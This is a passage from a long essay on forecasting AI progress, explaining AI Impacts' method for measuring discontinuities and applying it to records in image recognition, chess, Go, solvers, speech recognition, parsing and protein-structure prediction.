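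Mitchell's estimate for analogical reasoning, 8.5%, also looks much too low. Mitchell's own research used letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Language models could solve most simple puzzles of this kind by the early 2020s. Epoch AI's formula predicts that a model with Claude Fable 5's index score would get about 97% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Such puzzles cover only part of analogical reasoning, but researchers in the 1990s considered that part central.

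Physical skills have advanced more slowly. Dollar put progress in robotic grasping at under 2% of the distance to human ability, and Legault put robotics at 7.5%. No one can check those exact figures, but METR's two-minute estimate for making coffee suggests that physical skills still lagged far behind software in late 2025.

Explaining AI systems' behaviour has also stayed difficult. In the 2023 survey, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, preprint). In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving, but Anthropic did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

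For other fields, it is unclear how to check the estimates. Shanahan's field, knowledge representation, traditionally meant storing facts and rules explicitly so that a program could reason with them. Language models answer factual questions without such a store, so the field's goal may be much closer than progress in its traditional methods would suggest. Meese studies how people see, so the 5% for early vision may describe scientific understanding rather than machine ability.

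Experts also misjudged distances when they forecast dates directly. In October 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 17 years before it could install the wiring in a new house, 22 before it could routinely produce theorems fit for top journals, and 27 before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Of the three tasks, the researchers had placed this one furthest away, so its early completion casts doubt on experts' sense of the remaining distance as well as on straight-line forecasts.

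Hanson's forecast was conditional on the pace staying the same, and the pace in language changed. In robotic grasping, a straight line is still hard to tell apart from a curve that rises mostly at the end, because both allow for decades of little visible progress. In Xu and Shulman's example, the dollar reaches 1% of the target amount after 193 years, with only 48 years remaining.

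## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That jump and the 2024 jump in Epoch AI's index are measured in different units, but we can compare them by calculating how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce each one. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, has done this for technologies from pyramids to chess programs. It wanted to know how often progress jumps, as a starting point for judging whether AI will make a sudden jump on its way to human ability.

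### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Choose a metric and list the records with their dates.
2. For each new record, judge whether the earlier ones rose in a straight line or exponentially, and from which year to count.
3. Find the yearly rate by averaging between the first and last of those earlier records.
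4. Divide the new gain by the yearly rate, which gives the gain in years of earlier progress.
5. Subtract the years that passed since the previous record.

The result is the *discontinuity*, the number of years by which the new record came early. For a straight-line trend that gains *r* units a year, the formula is

discontinuity = (new − old)/r − t

where *t* is the time in years since the old record. For an exponential trend that grows by a fraction *g* each year, it is

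discontinuity = ln(new/old)/ln(1 + g) − t

In AI Impacts' example, a record had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

If the trend is exponential, two units a year at a level of 600 is annual growth of a third of a percent. At that rate, a rise from 600 to 800 takes about 86 years, and the discontinuity is about 81 years. The result also depends on how far back the trend goes. If the record had climbed from 500 to 600 over the previous fifty years, the straight-line rate would still be two units a year, but average exponential growth would be slightly higher, at 0.37% a year, and the discontinuity would be about 74 years.

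The choice of curve matters far more when a jump is very large. Explosives experts rate an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same job. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 in roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. With those rounded numbers, the exponential formula gives a jump of about 5,600 years, and the straight-line formula gives about three million. AI Impacts treated the trend as exponential and, using more exact data, got about 7,000 years. Nuclear weapons were centuries ahead of the trend on either curve.

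Catching up after a long stall does not count as a discontinuity, because the last step subtracts the time that passed. Suppose the record in the example had stood at 600 for a century before it rose to 800. The gain again equals 100 years of earlier progress, but 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. People using the technology would still see it improve by 200 units at once.

The method also leaves out the first appearance of anything. Every count that starts at zero goes from zero to one once, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that this step counts as infinitely many years of progress.

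### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years *substantial* and one of at least a hundred years *large*. It calls a discontinuity *robust* if a researcher judged that the new record clearly departed from an established trend. A record far from the best-fitting line is less surprising if the earlier records were few or scattered.

By April 2020 the group had examined 38 trends, although Grace's announcement also gives the number as 37. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page the group kept updating, has these totals:

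| | Ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, set a speed record for passengers and another for military payloads. Grace considers the number of events more meaningful, since anyone can define more metrics on which the same event would count as a discontinuity.

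Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the 1919 flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Grace would be surprised if closer checking added or removed more than three.

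The researchers went looking for jumps, so these figures are not a base rate. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and offering a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large, robust discontinuity, and AI Impacts treats such frequencies as a loose upper bound on how often discontinuities occur in similar technologies. Even in this selected group, only 1.4% of new records were jumps of that kind, though these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

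Grace nevertheless concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought. The group had earlier described jumps of more than ten years as rare, with about five verified cases. Part of the increase came from the calculation, which identifies many jumps that nobody would notice on a graph.

Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 occurred in 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as *product features*, meaning desirable qualities that are not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. Those trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A score on one narrow AI benchmark is arguably more like a product feature than a measure of overall value, so it could jump without a similar jump in AI's usefulness.

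Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, more fast progress may follow a jump.

The arithmetic may produce some of these coincidences. Suppose a trend suddenly becomes ten times faster and the next record comes two years later. That record represents 20 years of progress at the old rate, so the formula gives an 18-year discontinuity even though the level never jumped.

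### How judgement changes the answer

The first judgement is what to measure. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts calculated a jump equal to 2,085 years of earlier progress. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, ships were still faster, so the cable set no record.

The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, which had risen very little since the pyramids. But it was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time. That maximum had fallen when older buildings lost height, and it had been rising again since 1874.

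A metric can also have an unstated minimum requirement. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919 at roughly four times their speed, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Planes had improved gradually too, but they didn't count on this measure until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Grace estimates that it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the ocean. As with pass-or-fail scoring, a threshold turned years of gradual improvement into one large step. Anyone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted it.

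The second judgement is which shape of curve to fit to earlier progress. AI Impacts normally considers only straight lines and exponentials. On that basis, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had 11 discontinuities of at least ten years in tonnage and eight in weight, which together make up more than a fifth of the 88 discontinuities. But a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s fits the warship sizes more closely, and none of the 19 counts as a discontinuity when measured against it.

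The *Great Eastern* was much larger than the warships, but its discontinuity shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13 when measured against the hyperbola. That is close to the largest discontinuity possible on that curve, which reaches infinite ship size only about that long after the ship appeared. The hyperbola fit the past well but failed as a forecast, since by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. A curve that removes every jump from a record therefore doesn't necessarily describe the record better.

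The third judgement is which years to include. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no discontinuity of ten years or more if one straight line covers the whole history. With separate lines for different periods, it finds four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all from jet-powered vehicles. The choice matters a lot because the pace changed sharply in the 1960s. The record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year just before the second jet vehicle of the series, and by 164 just after it. A gain of 25 miles per hour is nearly 14 years of progress at the first rate and less than two months at the second.

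As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising record and starts a new one after two in a row. This keeps a single fluke from redefining normal progress, but it also affects how many jumps they find. The 1987 superconductor worked at a temperature about 58 degrees higher than the previous record, which had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, so the discontinuity was 140 years. Record temperatures then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. At that pace, the same gain would have been a discontinuity of only nine years, too small to report.

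The robust label removes some of this uncertainty by adding another judgement. The second of the great Egyptian pyramids, at Meidum, was more than a thousand years ahead of the calculated trend, but Grace did not count it as robust because nobody could say what to expect after the first. Book production in the century of the printing press was also far ahead of the best-fitting curve, but so was production in several other centuries. The more obvious change was that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

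### AlexNet and the ImageNet record

The winning error rates in the first three ImageNet contests were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The table applies the straight-line formula to the error rate, to log error and to the number of questions per error, which AI Impacts calls the inverse of the error rate.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity (years) |
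|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Log error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Questions per error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These results round to the three, four and six years that AI Impacts reports. Another of its pages, on when AI crossed the human range in image classification, gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, which would raise the results to about 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. All of these figures are under ten years, so AI Impacts does not list AlexNet as a substantial discontinuity.

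Yet Constantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, wrote that deep learning "clearly is a discontinuous advance" in image recognition, and the jump remained after the switch to log error. The two verdicts are compatible because Constantin and AI Impacts meant different things by a discontinuity. Constantin looked for a visible break in the graph, and on log error the 2012 step was five times as large as the one before it. AI Impacts required a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

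Ten years is a demanding standard for a contest that was improving this quickly. No program could have met it in 2012 on the raw error rate. Even a perfect program would have gained only 25.8 points, which is 10.75 years of progress at 2.4 points a year, or a discontinuity of 9.75 years after subtracting the year that had passed. To meet the standard, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 9.7% on log error, or about 13.3% on questions per error. The ten-year threshold comes from a search that covered centuries of bridges and ships, but for a company with a three-year research plan, a result that arrives four years early is already a serious surprise.

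Two earlier results also say very little about the trend. AI Impacts requires at least two before it will measure a discontinuity at all, so ImageNet only just qualified, and a straight line and an exponential both pass exactly through any two points. The yearly rate depends on a single difference of 2.4 points between two winning teams. A slightly better or worse winner in 2011 would have changed the answer completely, even with the same AlexNet:

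| Winning error rate in 2011 | Discontinuity on error rate | On log error | On questions per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0% | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 27.0% | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 14.2 years |

If the 2011 winner had made errors on 27% of the images, AlexNet would have counted as a substantial discontinuity on two of the three scales. A weaker result in 2011 makes the earlier trend look slower and AlexNet's improvement larger, and both effects increase the number of years of earlier progress that the jump represents. The finding of "no ten-year discontinuity" is therefore weak evidence that progress was continuous.

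The error rate went through 0.65 halvings in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and about 0.7 a year over the next two and a half years. Measured by log error, 2012 therefore looks like the first year of a faster trend rather than a one-off leap. In percentage points it looks more like a leap, because the error rate fell by 9.4 points that year and by fewer than five a year afterwards.

### Chess programs and a change of computers

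The other AI record in the investigation is the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays chess programs against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best program's Elo rating as a straight line from 1984 to 2018 and finds no discontinuity of ten years. The largest jump was about four years, in 2008, and it stands out only because the rest of the record is so regular. Constantin calls the same jump a discontinuity. AI Impacts' page about advanced AI reads the same record differently, dating the jump to 2007 and putting it at a little over five years.

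Some of the jump came from faster computers. In 2008 the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz machine to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory. At about the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader. Two other rating lists, which did not change their hardware, also recorded a large jump, so better software must explain part of it. The Swedish jump was larger than those on the other lists by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list gained when the hardware changed.

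### AlphaGo with and without its hardware

AI Impacts did not include the board game Go among its 38 trends. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called recent Go programs a "particularly important" case to check, with their ratings "adjusted for hardware".

In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the three-time European Go champion. The best earlier programs had played at the level of strong amateurs. The president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's advance a "large, sudden jump in strength".

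Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, examined how much of the jump came from computing power. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of many sizes. On the smallest, with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), it would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, two of the strongest earlier programs. The largest had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, though one from Facebook used 64 GPUs. Some earlier programs ran on much less. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, those at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two-core processors, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs against Fan Hui.

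Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 on the smallest set-up to well over 3,000 on the largest, a gap that implies odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of the largest set-up in a game between the two.

Discounting gains from a larger computer can shrink a discontinuity or remove it. Suppose, as an invented example, that Go programs have been gaining 100 points a year, and a new program beats the last record by 800 points a year after it was set. That is eight years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is seven years. If 600 of the 800 points came from a larger computer, the remaining 200 are two years of progress, and the discontinuity is one year. If 700 came from the larger computer, there is no discontinuity.

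No one can estimate those numbers precisely for AlphaGo, because the earlier programs never ran on comparable machines. Brundage judged that AlphaGo was probably an advance on equal hardware, though a much smaller one than the headline comparison suggested. AlphaGo's neural networks beat all existing programs even without the search through possible moves that those programs relied on, which suggests a real improvement in method.

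Besides the difference in hardware, DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on its Go project, whereas Facebook had one or two. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from an online Go server. The comparison with older programs left out the latest rivals, including Facebook's program, which had climbed two or three amateur grades within a few months, also by using neural networks.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was among the experts who had thought a victory like AlphaGo's was another decade away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' performance and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. But progress slowed after 2011, so a forecaster who extended the trend again in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo came "a few years ahead of schedule" on reported performance,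 but that it may not have been early at all after accounting for its extra hardware, data and staff.

One objection to such corrections is that they can explain away any jump. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant conceded that AlphaGo's rating might look continuous on a graph of DeepMind's internal versions from 2014 to 2018, but argued that someone can always find a metric, group or period after the fact that fits a straight line. The objection is fair for a graph of unpublished versions, because nobody outside DeepMind could have used it to make a forecast. It is weaker against the hardware correction, because DeepMind measured the effect of hardware directly by running the same program on different machines.

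Whether to correct for hardware depends on the purpose. Researchers studying the quality of algorithms should compare programs on equal hardware, but forecasting when a machine will beat the world champion requires the uncorrected record, because a rich company can buy more computers whenever it thinks the goal is worth the money. Heavy spending may also have contributed to the jump in explosives. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

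After 2015, AlphaGo kept improving faster than the earlier pace. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a gap of about 360 Elo points in five months. Games between two versions of one program may overstate the difference in their strength against other opponents, but the result suggests that progress in Go, like progress in image recognition measured by log error, had moved to a faster trend.

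## What performance records from before 2010 show

AlexNet's jump in 2012 is hard to judge because the ImageNet contest was only two years old. Other records go back much further and give a better idea of ordinary progress.

| Record | Years | Unit | Average rate | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 1957–2023 | Elo points | +42 a year | Nearly straight, with a jump in 2008 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 2007–2011 | Solving time | −19% a year | Faster in the second half |
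| Factoring large numbers | 1970s–2010 | Digits | +5.5 a year | Nearly straight |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 1972–2017 | Error in °F | −0.06 a year | Roughly steady decline |
| Transcribing phone calls | 1995–2017 | Word error rate | Halved every 7–8 years | Fast, slow, then fast again |
| Parsing English sentences | 1989–2008 | Accuracy | +0.2 points a year after 1992 | Flattens early |
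| Protein structures, hardest cases | 2006–2020 | Score from 0 to 100 | Little change until 2016 | Leaps in 2018 and 2020 |

### Chess since 1957

The first complete chess program, from 1957, played at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. That figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and is based on weak sources. The best program passed the highest human rating in 2006, 49 years later.

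Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found an average gain of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the top rating rose by 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020. The rate varied a lot within that period:

| Period | Top rating on the Swedish list | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007 | 1,631 to 2,935 | 57 |
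| 2007–2008 | 2,935 to 3,238 | 303 |
| 2008–2013 | 3,238 to 3,241 | 1 |
| 2013–2020 | 3,241 to 3,573 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3,573 to 3,586 | 4 |

The top rating jumped 303 points in 2008, equal to 4.3 years of progress at the earlier rate and close to the four-year discontinuity that AI Impacts reports. It then barely moved for five years. From 2007 to 2013 it rose by an average of 51 points a year, so someone who checked the list only in those two years would have seen neither the jump nor the stall.

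The faster test computer accounts for about 120 points of the jump, and better software for the other 183. Counting only the software gain shrinks the discontinuity to 2.2 years. However, the earlier rate also includes hardware gains, because the leading machines on the list went from 4 MHz in 1984 to 1,200 MHz in 2001. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates very roughly that hardware accounts for half of all progress in chess. If software alone had been adding 28 points a year, 183 points would be 6.5 years of software progress, and the discontinuity would be 5.5 years. Correcting both the jump and the trend gives a larger discontinuity than correcting neither.

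Chess programs kept improving even though gains on the Swedish list were slow in its last three years, before it closed at the end of 2023. According to the developers of Stockfish, the leading free program, version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15. Versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 over the version before, and version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44. These are best-case figures from matches between successive versions.

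Progress in the same matches looks less steady when measured in game pairs, which the developers also count. In each pair, both sides play the same opening once as White and once as Black. Version 16 won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost. For the next three versions, the ratio was up to 4.5, then four, then a little over three. A reader who saw only these ratios would conclude that progress was slowing, although the Elo gains hardly changed. Test conditions may have changed between releases.

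Ratings from different lists do not form a single series. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on its list for one chess variant and 3,829 on its list for another. Ratings within a single list also depend on hardware. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives Arasan 23.4 a rating of 3,524 on newer computers and 3,439 on older ones.

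### How much of the chess record is hardware

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, much more than Grace's estimate of half. But the 88% is a correlation, and software improved over the same decades as computers got faster. In a statistical fit that includes only computing power, much of the software's effect will appear as an effect of computing power.

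Running a newer program on older hardware separates the effects of hardware and software more directly. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test of Stockfish 8, which played at about 3,400 points on modern hardware. With its computing power cut to the level of a 1997 home computer, it still played at about 3,000. The best program on the Swedish list in 1997 had a rating of 2,418, about 980 points below Stockfish 8 on modern hardware. Faster hardware would account for about 400 of those points and better software for the other 580, or roughly three fifths. This split is rough because the two rating scales may not match exactly.

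The split between hardware and software gains also depends on the years compared, so no single percentage can describe the whole history of chess programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* points out that each increase in computing power adds fewer Elo points than the last. Hardware therefore accounts for a smaller share of the total gain over a longer period.

Programs that play the board game Go also improved steadily over decades, but their progress looked much less even over a few years. Grace found that they improved by about one stone, a unit of handicap, each year for three decades. But in a series of challenge matches against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three-year period. The matches used handicap steps of two stones, which made the record more uneven than the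 programs' real progress.

### Solvers and compound growth

A satisfiability solver looks for a way to make a long logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Contests record how long the best solvers take on thousands of such problems. Grace compared the results from 2007, 2009 and 2011, using problems that appeared in more than one contest.

Grace's summary gives an improvement of 5–15% a year, but most of the report's detailed results show faster improvement. Industrial and handmade problems took 19% less time each year on average. For randomly generated problems, the time fell by 12% a year at the quicker end of the range and 29% a year at the slower end.

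Small yearly gains add up to large differences over two decades:

| Yearly improvement | Speed-up after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 5% faster | 2.7 times |
| 10% faster | 6.7 times |
| 10% less time | 8.2 times |
| 15% faster | 16 times |
| 19% less time | 68 times |
| Twice as fast | about 1 million times |

A program that needs 10% less time is 11% faster, so "10% faster" and "10% less time" give different results. The table also extrapolates from four years of data to twenty, and progress was uneven even within those four years. For industrial and handmade problems, solving time fell by 13% a year between the first two contests and by 36% a year between the last two. The organisers changed their computers before the 2011 contest, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference.

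The average also depends on the mix of problems. Performance improved by 9% a year on problems that initially took less than a second, and by 24% on those that took more than 100 seconds. A contest with more hard problems would therefore have shown faster progress from the same programs. Adding up the times would have a similar effect, because a few very slow problems would dominate the sum. Grace avoided this by giving every problem equal weight.

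Problems that people pick afterwards to illustrate progress show far more of it than problems fixed in advance. In one collection of past results, the time to solve a single satisfiability problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold speed-up. Programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year. Grace warns that this field attracted attention because it had improved so much. Contests that fixed their problems in advance are better evidence of typical progress.

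Grace estimated that across the six areas in the report, gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, so software would account for a third to a half of the total. If hardware made a task 1,000 times faster, software would have made it another 30 to 1,000 times faster. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

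Individual cases can fall far outside that range. Faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped them up a further ten-millionfold. This example is probably not typical, because it comes from a report that apparently aimed to win support for large simulations.

In other records, nobody can separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. The processor time spent on each record also rose about 10,000-fold after 1990, so part of this steady growth reflects people's willingness to use more computers for longer.

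### Speech recognition

The usual measure for speech recognition is the *word error rate*, the number of words a program gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The chart in *Speech to Text*, from the US standards institute NIST, starts in 1988 and shows error rates on a logarithmic scale for tests on people reading aloud, news broadcasts and conversations.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how speech recognition tests became harder over time. Early tests used a small vocabulary and carefully controlled grammar, and later ones used newspaper text, broadcasts and finally phone calls. A line through the best result on each new test could therefore stay flat while programs improved on every test.

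Error rates in speech recognition depended heavily on the type of speech. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) report in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate on news broadcasts fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% a year later. For phone calls, ISIP lists the best results in the official 1997 tests as 35.1% on Switchboard-II, a collection of calls between strangers, and 53.7% on CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives.

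The longest record is for phone calls between strangers. Its figures up to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015), and the last figure is from the 2017 revision of Xiong and colleagues' paper.

| Period | Word error rate | Points gained a year | Halvings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.7 | 0.23 |
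| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 2004–2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.8% | 1.1 | 0.23 |

Progress in the last period was less than a quarter as fast as in the first when measured in percentage points, but equally fast when measured in halvings of the error rate. The middle period was slow on both scales, so the slowdown is not just an effect of the unit. The 1995 and 2004 results come from different test recordings, but the 19.3%, 8.0% and 5.8% results all come from the same set from 2000 and show the same change of pace.

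It is harder to determine when progress resumed. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* shows that the official series included English phone calls until late 2004 and then moved to recordings of meetings. Most of the supposed stall therefore falls in years when there was no official test of phone calls. If nothing improved between 2004 and 2011, the error rate must have fallen by 0.23 halvings a year from 2011 to 2015, the same pace as in the late 1990s. If progress was steady, the error rate fell by 0.08 halvings a year for all 11 years. The results from 2004 and 2015 fit both accounts.

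Many people date the recovery to 2011, when Seide, Li and Yu used deep neural networks to transcribe phone calls. On one test, their network cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. But both figures are for fairly simple systems, and 18.5% was worse than the 15.2% that IBM's much more elaborate system had achieved on another test in 2004. The 2011 result was a large improvement in method but not a new record. Saon and colleagues describe the effect as levelling the field, because several groups could now reach 12–14% with much simpler systems. Lower records came later, as researchers combined several networks and trained them on more data.

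### Human accuracy as a moving target

In 2015 Saon and colleagues expected programs to match human accuracy on these calls within a decade, taking the human error rate to be about 4%. Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its system had reached human level, but it had also measured human accuracy again.

Xiong and colleagues traced the 4% figure to a "personal communication" with no clear origin. They sent the test recordings to professional transcribers, who handled them as part of their normal weekly work. The transcribers made errors on 5.9% of the words in calls between strangers and 11.3% in calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, both still well above the old 4% figure.

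IBM repeated the measurement in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and found lower human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%. IBM concluded that programs could soon match people on calls between strangers, but called human parity on calls between friends and relatives "a distant dream". The date when a machine reaches human level can therefore depend on how carefully the humans work. By 2022, one research system was clearly more accurate than commercial human transcribers on calls between strangers, but commercial programs were still less accurate than those transcribers.

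### Parsing, translation and predicting text

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Researchers had parsing programs in the 1950s, but Grace found no tests on real text before 1989. The best reported accuracy was 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008.

Progress in this record slows on either scale. Errors fell from 23% in 1989 to 10% in 1992, or 0.4 halvings a year. By 2008 they had fallen only to 6.8%, or 0.03 halvings a year. However, the early results came from different texts and scoring methods, which may partly explain the rapid improvement between 1989 and 1992. Researchers also worried that later programs had adapted too closely to a few popular collections of text.

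The record for translation is even less usable. The standard measure, BLEU, scores a machine translation from 0 to 1 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. In the official tests, the best score for Chinese to English was about 0.30 in 2008 and 0.32 in 2012. For Arabic to English, it fell from 0.48 to about 0.40 over the same period. The Arabic score fell because the test texts changed, not because the programs got worse, and scores on different texts are hard to compare.

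BLEU scores also don't always reflect improvements that readers notice. When Google introduced neural translation in 2016, its scores were unremarkable, but human judges rated the new translations 60–87% better. Grace writes that one more percentage point of accuracy probably matters much more to users when a translation is already 90% right than when it is 30% right.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Results from the 1990s can rarely be compared with recent ones because the score depends on the text and vocabulary used, although perplexity seems better suited to a long record in that it needs no human judges. One part of Microsoft's speech system, using a vocabulary of 30,500 words, scored 69 on transcripts from a 1997 test. This means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 69 equally likely words.

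Constantin compared these fields in 2017 and concluded that deep learning had produced jumps in image and speech recognition but not in chess, Go or most language tasks. Scores on analogy questions from college admission tests, for example, had risen in a fairly straight line without deep learning. Constantin suggested that deep learning might be best suited to images and sounds.

The longer records only partly support this. In speech, the 2011 jump appears when one compares similar systems, but not in the series of best results. In language, the comparison ended just too early. Language models now dominate graphs of AI progress, so the largest later change came in a field where an observer in 2017 saw no break.

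### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of small units that fold into complicated shapes. In a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences before the measured structures become public. A score of 0 means the prediction has nothing in common with the measured structure, and 100 means a perfect match. Each round uses new proteins, which makes it hard to train on the answers but also makes some rounds harder than others.

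On the hardest proteins, where no similar structure is available as a guide, the best team's median score was around 40 in 2016 and had not been much higher in the previous decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

To test whether these leaps depend on the scale, suppose that the best score rose from 30 to 40 between 2006 and 2016. The table shows how many years early each result then came, using that decade as the earlier trend for both:

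| Scale | 2018 result | 2020 result |
|---|---|---|
| Score, in points | 17 years | 26 years |
| Log error | 23 years | 73 years |
| Log odds | 15 years | 33 years |

Both results are at least 15 years early on every scale, so no ordinary change of unit removes the leaps. Their size depends much more on the earlier trend. If the same ten points had all come between 2014 and 2016, progress would already have reached five points a year, and the two results would be only about two and four years early. If the trend were taken from 2016 to 2018, at 9.5 points a year, AlphaFold 2 would be one year early. The leaps look so large because the baseline is long, and over the full decade the evidence for them is strong.

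A score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement, so the best programs went from less than halfway up the scale to near its practical limit in four years. Scores on this test can't rise much further, which makes it hard to tell whether the faster pace would have lasted.

More computing power may explain some of the gain. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computation went with 6.7 more points. At that rate, the 28-point gain between the two versions of AlphaFold would have required about 15,000 times as much computation. But after reviewing around 200 papers, they could find or estimate computing figures for only five systems, including both AlphaFolds. With so few, they could not separate the effect of computing power from that of a new design.

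### Computing power before and after 2010

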